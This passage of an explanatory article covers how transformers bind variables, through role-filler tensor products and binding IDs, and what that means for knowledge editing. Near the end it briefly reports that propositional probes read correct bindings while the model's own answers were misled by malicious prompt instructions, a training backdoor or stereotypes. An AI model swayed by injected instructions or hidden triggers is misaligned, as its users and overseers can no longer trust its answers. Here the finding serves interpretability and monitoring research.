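# Do transformers bind variables in shared slots, and what does that mean for editing?

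## What binding, slots and edits are

In the study of neural networks, variable binding means keeping track of which item fills which position in a structure, or which property belongs to which thing. A language model that processes "the square is red and the circle is blue" has to associate red with the square and blue with the circle. People do this easily, but it is difficult for a network that represents everything as long lists of numbers. Cognitive scientists raised the same problem about the brain long before large language models existed.

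How a model binds matters for changing what it has learned. Knowledge editing methods correct one fact in a trained model without retraining it, by altering a small part of its weights, the numbers that training sets. If the model keeps one internal representation per person, and every fact about that person passes through it, changing one fact should also change whatever follows from it. If the model instead stores each fact as a separate association, an edit corrects one answer and leaves the consequences unchanged. Most of the evidence about which description is more accurate comes from transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude.

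### Inside a transformer

A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, several dozen of them in a large model. The vector that the model holds for one token at one layer is the token's hidden state. A layer does not replace the hidden state but adds to it:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

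The residual stream is the running sum of these updates across layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes it as a shared channel where later components can read whatever earlier ones write.

Attention moves information between tokens. An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. In the usual autoregressive model, which produces text from left to right, each head compares the current token with itself and earlier tokens to set their weights, then adds a weighted sum of their transformed hidden states to the current one. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block then processes each token separately. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a head brings "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together in one token's residual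 stream, and an MLP block turns the pair into a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge.

MLP blocks also seem to hold much of what a model has learned about the world. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains a common reading of them as key-value memories. Each neuron has a key, a pattern it detects in the hidden state, and a value, a vector it adds in proportion to how well the pattern matches. On this reading, the weights would store the Colosseum's location as keys that respond to "Colosseum" and values that push the output towards "Rome". This is a simplification. Large models often hold the same information in several places, as Barez and colleagues point out, so a component with a strong effect on an answer may still be a small part of the mechanism.

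### Probes and patching

To find out whether a hidden state contains some piece of information, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the hidden state, such as whether the person under discussion is tall. The probe is often just one matrix of learned numbers. If it predicts well on new texts, the information is present, but the model may not use it. Later layers may never read the property. The probe may also be detecting something correlated with the property, and a flexible enough probe can construct the property from noise. Researchers check for this last problem by training the same probe on random labels, but that control doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

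Activation patching tests whether a model's output depends on particular activations by changing them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the procedure with a factual question. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwriting the activations at one chosen place with the saved ones and letting the rest of the computation proceed normally. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the patched activations carried the identity of the landmark and the later computation depended on them. This evidence is causal because the experimenter intervened only at that place and the answer changed, whereas a probe only reads activations.

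Patching can also mislead. Copying activations from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore an answer, while copying corrupted activations into an intact run tests whether they are necessary. These tests can give different results. If either of two heads can do a job, corrupting one changes nothing, and an experimenter may wrongly conclude that it was irrelevant. Some models have backup heads that become active when another fails, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70 percent of the lost effect. A patch also traces only the difference between its two prompts. If one asks where the Louvre is and the other where the Colosseum is, both use whatever machinery recognises a question about location, so patching between them cannot reveal it.

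In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) show that whether a model uses a piece of information in its activations can depend on the question. They gave Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, descriptions of eight characters with one trait each. A probe could read a character's trait almost perfectly from the tokens that described that character, and with high accuracy from the tokens that described the next one. For the patching tests, which replace activations, they used short lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." Patching Alice's tokens changed the model's answer to whether anyone in the list was tall. Patching Bob's tokens, where Alice's trait was also decodable, barely changed that answer. The model did use the copy on Bob's tokens for another question, since patching there shifted its answer to "Who came after Alice?"

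### The binding problem

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, start from the simplest way to represent a sentence as a vector, which is to add up the vectors of its words. If "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), then "dogs jump" is (2.6, 1.5). That records well enough which concepts are present. But addition ignores order:

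cats + chase + dogs = dogs + chase + cats

"Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same vector, and no later computation can recover who is chasing whom. The same goes for 4 − 7 and 7 − 4. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) discusses a version of this problem for objects under an older name, the "superposition catastrophe". If red, blue, square and circle are all combined without any grouping, there is no way to tell which colour goes with which shape.

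A transformer has more information than a plain sum provides, because it keeps a hidden state for every token and its input includes information about word order. The problem returns wherever one vector combines information from several tokens. Attention does this by taking a weighted sum. Unless the vectors in that sum encode their position or owner, the result doesn't reliably preserve that information.

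One solution is to use a separate vector for each pairing, such as cats-as-subject and cats-as-object. The two sentences then get different sums. McCoy and colleagues doubt that language models work like this, because every combination of word and position would need its own independent vector. With 50,000 words and 20 positions, that is a million vectors, and what the model learned about cats-as-subject would not carry over to cats-as-object.

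The more economical solution gives one vector to each role (a position in a structure, such as "subject") and one to each filler (the item that occupies the position), and combines them by a fixed rule. Any filler can then go into any role, even if the two never occurred together in training. Tensor product representations, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990, are a prominent example. Recovering the filler of a given role is called unbinding. *Distributed neural encoding of binding to thematic roles* (2021) proposes a related hypothesis about the brain, in which the activity pattern for "The cat chased the dog" is the sum of a pattern for the cat as chaser and a pattern for the dog as chased. It doesn't specify the rule that forms each of those two patterns.

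### Three meanings of "shared slot"

A shared slot is a representation that a model reuses across contexts, so that every computation that reads it gets whatever an earlier one wrote there. The term covers at least three different things, which people often confuse.

A slot can mean a reusable role that any filler can occupy. The evidence for roles comes from interventions on sentence structure. McCoy and colleagues took the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" and moved "clever" from the subject adjective role to the object adjective role. The model then behaved as if the lawyer were clever instead of the doctor.

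(b) It can mean a record of an entity that the model builds while it processes a prompt. Bogdan and Lindsey's "current-entity slot" is a set of directions in the hidden state that encodes the traits of whichever character the text is describing. The directions are the same for Alice and Bob, but the traits they encode come from the prompt, so a new prompt without those characters starts with no record of them.

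(c) It can mean a single representation of an entity, learned in training, that the model uses to store and retrieve facts about that entity. This sense is the most directly relevant to knowledge editing, because an edit changes the model's weights and has to work in prompts that don't mention the edit.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. A model could use general roles for subject and object and still store everything it learned about a person as scattered phrases. It could also build a record of a character from a prompt and answer every question about her, yet have nothing about her in its weights.

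Even the preconditions for (c) seem to vary with architecture. In an autoregressive model, the hidden state on a person's name can draw only on the words up to that point. If the prompt is "Liv Aronsen is a citizen of", the model processes the name before it sees the relation, so the same hidden state could serve questions about her citizenship, birthplace or profession. Masked diffusion language models fill in blanks anywhere in a text and can use the words on both sides. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that these models combine the entity with the queried relation early, and that differently worded queries about one fact occupy a region of states instead of a single point. A shared starting point also wouldn't show that facts are stored together, because many lookups could begin from the same hidden state and each fetch its answer from different weights.

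### An edit to follow through

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. An edit keeps the subject and the relation and swaps the object. *RIPPLECOT* (2024), for example, illustrates the format by changing Stephen King's citizenship from American to British. An invented person is easier to reason about. Liv Aronsen, then, is a fictional violinist, born in Bergen, who performs under the name Livaro and founded the equally fictional Havn Quartet. A model has learned all this in training, along with her citizenship, and someone now edits that:

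(Liv Aronsen, citizenship, Norway) → (Liv Aronsen, citizenship, Japan)

Several other answers should now change. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) sorted such consequences into types and built a benchmark on them. The currency of the country she is a citizen of should change from the krone to the yen. This is a two-hop question, which chains two facts, and the unstated item linking them (the bridge entity) is now Japan. The model should also give the new citizenship when the question calls her Livaro or describes her as the founder of the Havn Quartet. Her birthplace and her brother Nils's Norwegian citizenship should stay the same. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) still scores its edits on four of Cohen and colleagues' types. Propagation is the wanted spread of an edit to the facts it implies, and spillover is unwanted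 spread to anything else. Locality is the degree to which unrelated facts stay as they were.

The boundary between the two lists is not always sharp. The edit makes it more likely that she now lives in Tokyo and speaks Japanese, but it implies neither. Citizenship can also take more than one value, and Cohen and colleagues treat adding an object to such a relation differently from replacing one. This edit is a replacement, so it removes Norway.

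| Question after the edit | Right answer | With one stored representation | With separate associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liv Aronsen's citizenship? | Japan | Japan | Japan |
| Currency of the country she is a citizen of? | Yen | Yen | Krone, unless the question happens to use the edited association |
| Livaro's citizenship? | Japan | Japan | Norway |
| Citizenship of the Havn Quartet's founder? | Japan | Japan | Norway, with the same exception |
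| Her birthplace? | Bergen | Bergen, if the edit changes nothing but citizenship | Bergen |
| Her brother's citizenship? | Norway | Norway | Norway |

Both pictures predict success on the edited question, so testing only that question cannot distinguish them. Their predictions differ for her stage name, her description and the currency. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes the pattern that separate storage predicts, using an invented family. An edit makes Carol the father of Alice, but the model still treats Rose as Alice's mother, although the family rule in the example implies that her mother should now be Carol's spouse, Mary.

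A shared representation also carries risks. An edit that moves the whole representation of Liv Aronsen towards that of a typical Japanese violinist would get the currency right but might also change her birthplace to Osaka. If the edit altered how the model reads the citizenship role in general, a slot in sense (a), the model could treat Nils and everyone else as Japanese citizens too. With separate associations, her birthplace would stay Bergen for the same reason that her currency would stay the krone.

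A wrong answer about the currency does not by itself refute shared storage. The model also has to find Japan in an early enough layer to look up the yen in a later one, and it may fail at that step even if it stores the new citizenship in the right place. If the model linked Livaro to Liv Aronsen before the edit, the stage name is a cleaner test because it needs no second fact about Japan.

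## Role-filler binding and whether activations have that structure

Roles and fillers entered the study of neural networks through an argument that networks needed them. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn observed that some mental abilities occur together. For example, anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". This is easy to explain if thinking works with symbols, because the two sentences contain the same parts in different positions. The neural networks of the time didn't explain it, since a network could be trained to handle the first sentence and not the second. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a network could reliably have both abilities only if it implemented a system of symbols. The symbols would then explain the behaviour, and the network would be the hardware that ran them.

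Paul Smolensky's answer to this challenge was tensor product representations, a method for encoding symbolic structure in vectors that he set out in full in 1990. He did not think the networks of his day could learn to represent language this way, but he expected that if a later network did, explaining how would require an analysis like his. McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, argue that large language models are such networks.

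### The tensor product

Smolensky's rule for combining a filler vector f with a role vector r is the tensor product, written f ⊗ r. It multiplies every number in f by every number in r and sets out the results in a grid, with a row for each number in f and a column for each number in r. The whole structure is the sum of the grids:

S = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ

To recover the filler of role j, one multiplies S by an unbinding vector uⱼ, chosen so that rᵢ · uⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Every term except the wanted one then disappears:

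S uⱼ = f₁ (r₁ · uⱼ) + f₂ (r₂ · uⱼ) + … + fₙ (rₙ · uⱼ) = fⱼ

Such vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. This requires the role vectors to have at least as many dimensions as there are roles. If there are more roles than dimensions, unbinding can still work approximately.

Independent roles can still overlap, which matters for editing. Suppose a model held two facts about Liv Aronsen in this form. The role vectors are r₁ = (1, 0) for citizenship and r₂ = (0.6, 0.8) for birthplace. Both have length 1, and their overlap r₁ · r₂ is 0.6. The filler vectors are (4, 0) for Norway and (5, 10) for Bergen. The citizenship grid has rows (4, 0) and (0, 0), and the birthplace grid has rows (3, 4) and (6, 8), so their sum S has rows (7, 4) and (6, 8).

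The unbinding vector for birthplace is u₂ = (0, 1.25), because r₁ · u₂ is 0 and r₂ · u₂ is 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Multiplying S by u₂ gives (5, 10), which is the vector for Bergen. A later computation that used r₂ instead to read the birthplace would get (7.4, 10), which is the Bergen vector plus 0.6 times the Norway vector.

Now someone edits her citizenship to Japan, with the vector (0, 4). The clean way to do this is to add the difference between the two fillers in the citizenship role:

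(f_new − f_old) ⊗ r₁ = (−4, 4) ⊗ (1, 0)

| How the model reads birthplace | Before the edit | After the edit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With u₂ = (0, 1.25) | (5, 10) | (5, 10) | None |
| With r₂ = (0.6, 0.8) | (7.4, 10) | (5, 12.4) | (−2.4, 2.4), or 0.6 of the edit |

The edit is identical in both rows and does not change the birthplace term of S. Whether it still affects the birthplace that later layers read depends on how much the roles overlap and how those layers read them. If the roles were at right angles, r₂ would be its own unbinding vector and the two readings would give the same result.

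An editor can also cause spillover by writing in the wrong direction, because r₁ has to be estimated. Suppose the estimate is (0.8, 0.6), which lies between the two roles and equals 0.35 r₁ + 0.75 r₂. Even with perfect unbinding, the model's value for her citizenship would change by about a third of the intended amount, and its value for her birthplace would change by three quarters of it.

Perfect unbinding can also amplify noise, because the unbinding vectors get longer as the roles get closer together. The vector u₂ has length 1.25 when the overlap is 0.6 and about 7 when it is 0.99, and any noise in S grows by the same factor. A model with many similar roles might therefore do better overall with a readout that lets through a little of the other roles' fillers.

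A hidden state is a list of numbers and not a grid, so the version of the theory that researchers test adds a step. It flattens S into a vector and passes it through a learned matrix W and a constant vector b:

h = W vec(S) + b

W can stretch, rotate and compress the grid, so the roles need not be visible in any single number of h. Replacing only the filler f_old with f_new in role r still shifts h by a simple expression, W vec((f_new − f_old) ⊗ r), which generally changes every number in h by a small, exact amount. A grid of the form f ⊗ r is a rank-one matrix, and one well-known family of editing methods adds a rank-one matrix to a model's weights.

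### Rival accounts

The main competitor is the linear representation hypothesis, which much of the research on language models' internals assumes, often without stating it. In the formal version that Zhang and McCoy (2026) give in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, a hidden state is a sum of vectors with one vector for each concept present:

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Experiments have often supported the hypothesis. For example, researchers at Anthropic found a component of one model's activations that represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it, the model kept mentioning the bridge. But if the concepts are just words, the hypothesis still doesn't explain how the model binds each word to its role.

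A separate vector for each role-filler pair would avoid this, but that account is hard to distinguish from Smolensky's theory. A tensor product representation is also a sum with one vector per pair, so the two accounts can fit a fixed set of sentences equally well. They differ in how the pair vectors relate to each other. In a tensor product representation, the vectors for "doctor" and "subject" determine the vector for doctor-as-subject, whereas if the pairs are atomic, with no shared parts, nothing constrains that vector.

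If bindings are built from shared role and filler vectors, an editor could change Norway to Japan with the same filler difference for both citizenship and birthplace, changing only the role vector. If each role-filler pair is atomic, the editor would have to find the right change separately for every role.

Circular convolution, which Tony Plate introduced in 1991 for his holographic reduced representations, is a different kind of rival. It keeps the idea of combining a role vector with a filler vector but produces a vector of the same length as the two inputs. For vectors of three numbers, the first number of the result is

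f₁r₁ + f₂r₃ + f₃r₂

and the other two follow the same pattern. All nine products in the tensor product's grid appear, folded into three sums. This saves a great deal of space, at the price of a noisier recovery of the filler.

The folding is a linear operation on the grid, so an equation with a free matrix W can reproduce it. McCoy and colleagues point out that all the major schemes of this type are special cases of the equation they fit. A good fit therefore supports the family as a whole but doesn't show which scheme a network uses. That is enough for their claim, which is only that networks bind by multiplying and combine by adding. Editing also depends on the particular scheme, because schemes differ in how cleanly one filler separates from the rest.

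### Fitting the equation to a network

The method for testing this comes from McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*. They studied recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. Each network's encoder turned a list of up to six digits into a single vector, and its decoder had to produce an answer from that vector alone.

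The researchers first guessed what the roles might be, for example positions counted from the left. They then fitted a vector for each digit and each role, along with the matrix W, to bring the equation's output as close as possible to the encoder's. Finally, they removed the encoder, fed the equation's output to the original decoder without retraining it, and counted how often the whole answer was right. The method is now called DISCOVER.

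The best roles depended on what the network had learned to do:

| Task | Positions from the left | Positions from the right | Both | Order ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the list | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Reverse it | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Alternate between its two ends | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Sort it | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

The order of the input doesn't affect a sorted list, and in the sorting row, an equation that ignored order did about as well as any other. Networks seem to learn roles mainly when their task requires them.

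In the same study, no set of roles fitted a network that processed the list in both directions, although that network had learned its task to only 83 percent accuracy. The results for ordinary English were also weak. The study tested four sentence encoders, which were then standard tools for turning a sentence into a vector, and an equation that ignored word order came close to matching them on most tests. Structured roles helped on one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. For an encoder called SPINN, a classifier assigned the same label to the equation's output as to the real vector 76 percent of the time when the roles were based on a syntax tree, and 58 percent of the time when the equation ignored word order. Nothing the team tried fitted a second encoder, Skip-thought.

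Eight years later McCoy and colleagues repeated the small-scale tests on more kinds of network, including transformers. An ordinary transformer can avoid the binding problem on such tasks by keeping one letter in each token's hidden state. They therefore also built a transformer whose decoder could access only the first token, so the network had to encode the whole list in one vector. Across four architectures and three tasks, roles that combine the left and right positions reproduced the correct output at least 97 percent of the time on average, and over 99 percent in all but one case.

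### Full stops and whole prompts in large language models

The first test on large language models used the hidden state at the full stop. A model that processes text from left to right can have information about a whole sentence only once the sentence is over, so the full stop is a natural place for that information to collect. McCoy and colleagues trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from this hidden state in seven models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. They then gave the decoder the equation's output in place of the hidden state, and it perfectly reconstructed sentences like "The spy helped the poet".

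With more varied sentences, however, roles based on word position did clearly better than roles based on grammar. They still did better when the decoder had to output a grammatical analysis. The activation at the full stop apparently holds something closer to an ordered list of words than a record of who did what to whom. Because the decoder was a new network, this test could not show that the language models themselves use the information it read.

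The second test removed that weakness. The team gave one model, OpenAI's openly available GPT-OSS-20b, six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, working out what a short Python program returns, and three ways of rewriting a sentence, such as turning it into the passive. For every input token that varied between examples, they replaced the hidden states at all 25 layers with the equation's output, then let the model answer. With the best set of roles, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's on every task.

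Those roles depend on which token's hidden state holds the item, so they are less like a single shared slot than the word "subject" suggests. Each hidden state holds its own token and all the tokens before it. In "The spy helped the poet", the hidden state at "helped" holds "spy" in one role, and the hidden state at "poet" holds it in another. Equations that allowed only one role-filler pair per token did worse on all six tasks. On this account, a model records the subject of a sentence again at each later token instead of in a single place, so an experimenter who wants to turn the spy into an astronaut has to change every record.

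### Moving a word to another role

The adjective experiment, in which a clever doctor became a clever lawyer, tests whether the later computation uses the separate parts of the equation, which reproducing the model's answers can't show. McCoy and colleagues edited the hidden state by subtracting the vector that the equation predicts for one pair and adding the vector for another, leaving the rest unchanged. They ran 31 kinds of such edits on GPT-OSS, with 100 trials of each, and on average the model gave the answer that fitted the edited input 90.3 percent of the time.

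Edits that moved an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject worked in 98.0 percent of trials. The success rate was 95.8 percent for relative clauses such as "who surprised the gardener", 89.2 percent for prepositional phrases, and 95.0 percent for moving a letter from one Python list to another. Edits that replaced a filler also worked. Given −2 + 3 × −4, the model would normally answer −14. An edit that replaces the 3 with an 8 should change the answer to −34, and edits of this type succeeded in 97.8 percent of trials.

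The team then tried editing only the token in question, leaving the later records unchanged. This was nearly enough to replace one word with another, but the success rate fell substantially when moving a word to a new role. In this model, then, a word's identity is stored mostly on its own token, while its relations to other words are spread over many tokens.

Changing an adjective's grammatical role also changes its position in the sentence, so these edits might have altered only position. To test this, McCoy and colleagues paired edits that make the same change in position but different changes in grammatical role. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", moving "popular" to the librarian shifts it from the fifth word to the eighth. The same move in "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" causes the same shift, but here the librarian is part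 of a phrase that describes the tutor. If the edits changed only position, each should work in the other's sentence.

For sentences of this type, the correct edits succeeded at least 94 percent of the time and the exchanged edits at most 7 percent. The difference was less clear in sentences with relative clauses, where exchanged edits succeeded in up to 61 percent of trials. Position seems to explain part of the effect in those sentences.

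### Combinations the equation has not seen

This evidence does not yet rule out atomic pairs, because with enough dimensions the fitted equation can learn an independent vector for every pair in its training data. To separate the two accounts, McCoy and colleagues fitted the equation to examples in which certain words never filled certain roles, then tested it on examples in which they did.

Their chance baseline is demanding because it assumes the equation still conveys which words are present, but not where the n unseen ones go. A decoder that places those words at random will be right one time in n!, or one in 120 for five words.

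Almost every network beat this standard comfortably. In validation tests on three of the language models, with five unseen pairs in each example, the decoder reproduced the whole text 86 to 90 percent of the time. Accuracy was zero without a penalty during fitting that pushes the equation to use fewer dimensions, so that it cannot give each pair its own vector.

Because the result depends on the penalty, the researchers tested whether the penalty could produce it without any underlying structure. They built two artificial encoders, one a true tensor product representation and the other with a random vector for each pair. The equation fitted both well when it had seen every pair. On unseen pairs, it still fitted the first well but failed completely on the second, so the penalty does not produce success where there is no structure to find. The control also calls for caution about the earlier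 results, because the equation can fit familiar pairs well even if a network has no shared roles.

Arithmetic was the exception. With two unseen numbers in an expression, GPT-OSS gave the right answer 43 percent of the time in validation, compared with 50 percent for chance on the same measure. The evidence for shared parts is therefore good for words in sentences but missing for numbers in sums. Edits to numbers worked well, but they used pairs that had already been used to fit the equation.

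### Probes, analogies and patches from one equation

If hidden states really have this structure, the standard tools for studying them should be predictable from it. Zhang and McCoy tested this. McCoy is an author of both papers, so the test extends the same research programme and is not an independent check. The test used 29,645 sentences of the form "the linguist will see the student", with 77 occupations, 5 verbs, and roles for subject, verb and object.

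Zhang and McCoy first measured how much of the variation between hidden states the equation captures, as R², where 1 is a perfect reproduction. R² was between 0.90 and 0.94 for three embedding models, which are trained specifically to turn a text into one vector. For the full-stop vectors of three language models, it was 0.74 (GPT-OSS-20b), 0.71 (Qwen3-8B) and 0.64 (OLMo-2-13B). The equation therefore leaves 26% to 36% of the variation in the language models unexplained, even for sentences that differ in only three words. Zhang and McCoy suggest that these figures are lower because the full-stop vectors weren't trained to summarise a sentence.

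Analogies follow most directly. Take "the lawyer will help the student" and subtract "the doctor will help the student". The verb, the object and the constant b all cancel, which leaves

W vec((f_lawyer − f_doctor) ⊗ r_subject)

Adding this offset to "the doctor will see the baker" should give "the lawyer will see the baker", and it generally does. Offsets calculated from the equation worked at least as well as offsets between real hidden states.

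A linear probe is a form of unbinding. It undoes W, multiplies by uⱼ and compares the result with the known fillers. Zhang and McCoy built probes this way, without training them as classifiers. On the embedding model EmbeddingGemma, the constructed probe for the subject reached 100 percent accuracy, about the same as a trained one. On another, ModernBERT, it reached 90 percent, while the trained probe reached 99. The constructed probes tended to do badly where trained ones did, such as on some list positions in small recurrent networks. The probes for every role used the same set of filler vectors, so a subject probe and an object probe probably detect the same filler representations, bound to different roles.

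W often compresses a large grid into a much shorter vector, in one case from 4,096 numbers to 256, which leaves it without an exact inverse. The researchers instead use an approximate inverse, tuned on a batch of activations whose roles and fillers they already know. They say they have no principled explanation for why this works.

The same reasoning applies to sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. These sentences have 159 possible filler-role pairs, and an autoencoder may well have separate features for doctor-as-subject and doctor-as-object. Separate features don't imply that the model stores each pair separately. Zhang and McCoy could construct all 159 features from 82 filler vectors and 3 role vectors, and the constructed features reconstructed the hidden states with an average R² of 0.96.

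For activation patching, Zhang and McCoy used prompts such as "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", where the model should answer "actor". Patching in activations from the same prompt with "linguist" in place of "actor" changes the answer. They then replaced this patch with one they calculated by taking a real activation and applying the difference between "linguist" and "actor" in the subject role. Across layers and tokens, the effects of real and calculated patches correlated at 0.9998 or higher in all three language models.

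The near-perfect match is compatible with an R² of 0.64 because a calculated patch starts from a real activation and leaves unchanged everything the equation fails to explain. The result supports the formula for a clean swap, which is what an editor needs. It is not evidence that the equation describes the rest of the hidden state.

### How far the inference goes

In all of these large-model experiments, the researchers chose the roles in advance. For the GPT-OSS tasks, they wrote programs that assigned a role to every token. In arithmetic, a role can be as specific as "the second number, negated, in an expression that so far contains only a plus sign", so much of the expression has already been analysed before the fitting begins. McCoy and colleagues reply that they did this deliberately, because they wanted to know how networks encode structure, and that is easier to study when the structure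 is reasonably clear. They add that a related team used automatically learned roles in a 2020 study of recurrent networks.

The reply is fair for the question they asked, but it limits what one can conclude about any particular role. A set of roles richer than the network's own will also fit. For example, if a network tracked only positions from the left, an equation with positions from both ends would still match it perfectly. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to have found which roles a model uses. An editor who wanted to write to the "citizenship" role would need to know which roles the model uses.

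Richer role sets also have more parameters, which alone could improve the fit. The comparisons mostly count against this explanation. In the small networks, 21 roles based on position fit better than 729 based on neighbouring letters. For lists of words in the language models, 12 roles fit better than 301. However, in five of the six GPT-OSS tasks, the largest set tested fit best, including the 3,771-role set for Python programs.

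The sentences came from simple templates, with a few dozen occupations as nouns, and the tests on unseen pairs used even stricter templates. McCoy and colleagues note that a short conventional program could do all their tasks perfectly, but that this isn't true of most ordinary language. Grammatical roles also wouldn't be enough to tell characters apart in some simple prompts. For example, both names are subjects in "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." Other researchers have proposed that models keep such characters apart using arbitrary tags called binding IDs.

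An equation can also fit a model's activations without describing how the model computes them. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that a transformer calculates tensor products anywhere. They compare their work to describing the structure of a finished feather rather than studying how feathers grow. Their edits to GPT-OSS do show that its answers depend on something close to the structure they describe. The edits failed about one time in ten, which suggests to the team that the structure is only approximately there. Smolensky has called this position limitivism, the view that networks come close to being symbol systems without quite being them.

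McCoy and colleagues find further support in an odd result from the full-stop tests. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the decoder reconstructed 71 percent of complex sentences from the model's real hidden states and 96 percent from the equation's imitation of them. They infer that the decoder had come to rely on a symbolic pattern, which the equation supplies without the noise. That is plausible, but it also means the real hidden states contain something besides the pattern. Whether the rest is noise or something the model uses is an open question.

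The hardest fact to reconcile with the theory is that neural networks have often been bad at handling familiar words in new roles, the ability Fodor and Pylyshyn asked about. In one experiment that McCoy and colleagues cite, networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appeared only as the subject often made mistakes when it appeared as the object. Shared roles should have made that easy. McCoy and colleagues' own tests on unseen pairs do not contradict this result, because the pairs were left out only when fitting the equation. Most of them had presumably appeared many times in the language model's training data.

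They suggest that a network may build orderly representations only for combinations that appeared in its training data. Their example is word2vec, an early system that stores one vector per word in a table. There, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". The four entries line up because training fitted each of them to the same text, but nothing in the system connects them, so overwriting the entry for "king" would leave the entry for "queen" unchanged.

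## How models bind entities to attributes within a prompt

When a model reads "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." it has to get the pairing of names and attributes from the prompt and keep it in its hidden states until it needs it to answer a question. Grammatical roles don't determine who is tall, and the model can't have learned this in training, because Alice may be tall in one prompt and short in the next.

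### Tags that mark pairs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models do this with the arbitrary tags known as binding IDs. Their main task gave a model two people and two countries, as in "Alice lives in the capital city of France" and a matching sentence about Bob and Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. On their account, the model adds a tag to each name and each country:

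hidden state of person k = vector for the name + person tag k

hidden state of country k = vector for the country + country tag k

To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose tag matches his. Each token holds only one item and one tag, so adding them is enough, even though the role-filler formula multiplies them.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt subtracted the hidden state of the first country from that of the second and averaged the result over 500 samples. The identities of the countries average out, which leaves the difference between the two tags. Adding this difference to the first country and subtracting it from the second swaps their tags. In LLaMA-30B, the model's accuracy then changed as follows:

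| Tags swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

The measure compares only the two answers in the prompt, so an accuracy of zero means the model gave the other person's city. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The last row is the strongest evidence, because two interventions that only damaged the hidden states would not cancel out.

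In another test, Feng and Steinhardt altered the model's position signals so that the two people's tokens appeared to have swapped places. The answers hardly changed, which suggests the model was matching tags rather than locations.

The tags also work across tasks. In a version with three pairs, the researchers replaced the tags with ones estimated from other prompts. Tags from a task about coloured shapes brought accuracy to 71 percent, compared with 88 percent for tags from the same task and 33 percent for guessing. Tags from a task with longer biographies reached only 47 percent. Every sufficiently large model in the two families tested used binding IDs, but one question-answering task relied on a different mechanism.

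Mixtures of two tags often work as tags too, so the tags seem to form a continuous space. Tags that lie close together in this space are hard for the model to distinguish, which could become a problem when a prompt contains many pairs.

### Order of mention

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* that order of mention strongly influences these tags. Their prompts listed the contents of seven boxes ("The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M" and so on) and asked about one of them. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the hidden states of the box letters lined up along one direction in the order the boxes appeared.

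Moving the hidden state for Box Z one step along this direction made the model answer "stone", which belonged to the second box. Two steps produced "map", from the third box. Further steps continued down the list, though not perfectly, since the third step gave "map" again instead of "coat". Each position in the order seems to cover a range along the direction, so a step of fixed length can fall short of the next position or overshoot it.

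This is consistent with the position test. A long preamble shifts every token after it to a later position without changing which box comes first, and Dai and colleagues used such prompts to separate order from token position. A model could set the tag by order of mention when it processes the pair, then match the tag later regardless of where the tokens are.

*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes another set of directions that encode bindings. The overall structure persisted when the researchers shuffled or removed parts of the text, and steering along these directions still changed the model's answers.

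If tags mark pairs, it should be possible to find out who has which attribute without asking the model. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) introduces a tool that does this. Simple probes first detect names, countries, occupations and foods at individual tokens. The tool then attaches each attribute to the name whose tag is most similar to its own, producing propositions such as "Carol lives in Italy".

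The team trained these propositional probes on simple templates, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations, scoring within 10 percent of a benchmark based on prompting the model. They were more accurate than the model's own answers in three situations designed to mislead it: malicious instructions in the prompt, a backdoor from training, and gender stereotypes. A model can therefore hold the right binding and still give the wrong answer, so a change in its answer doesn't prove that the binding has changed.

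### Three ways to search a long list

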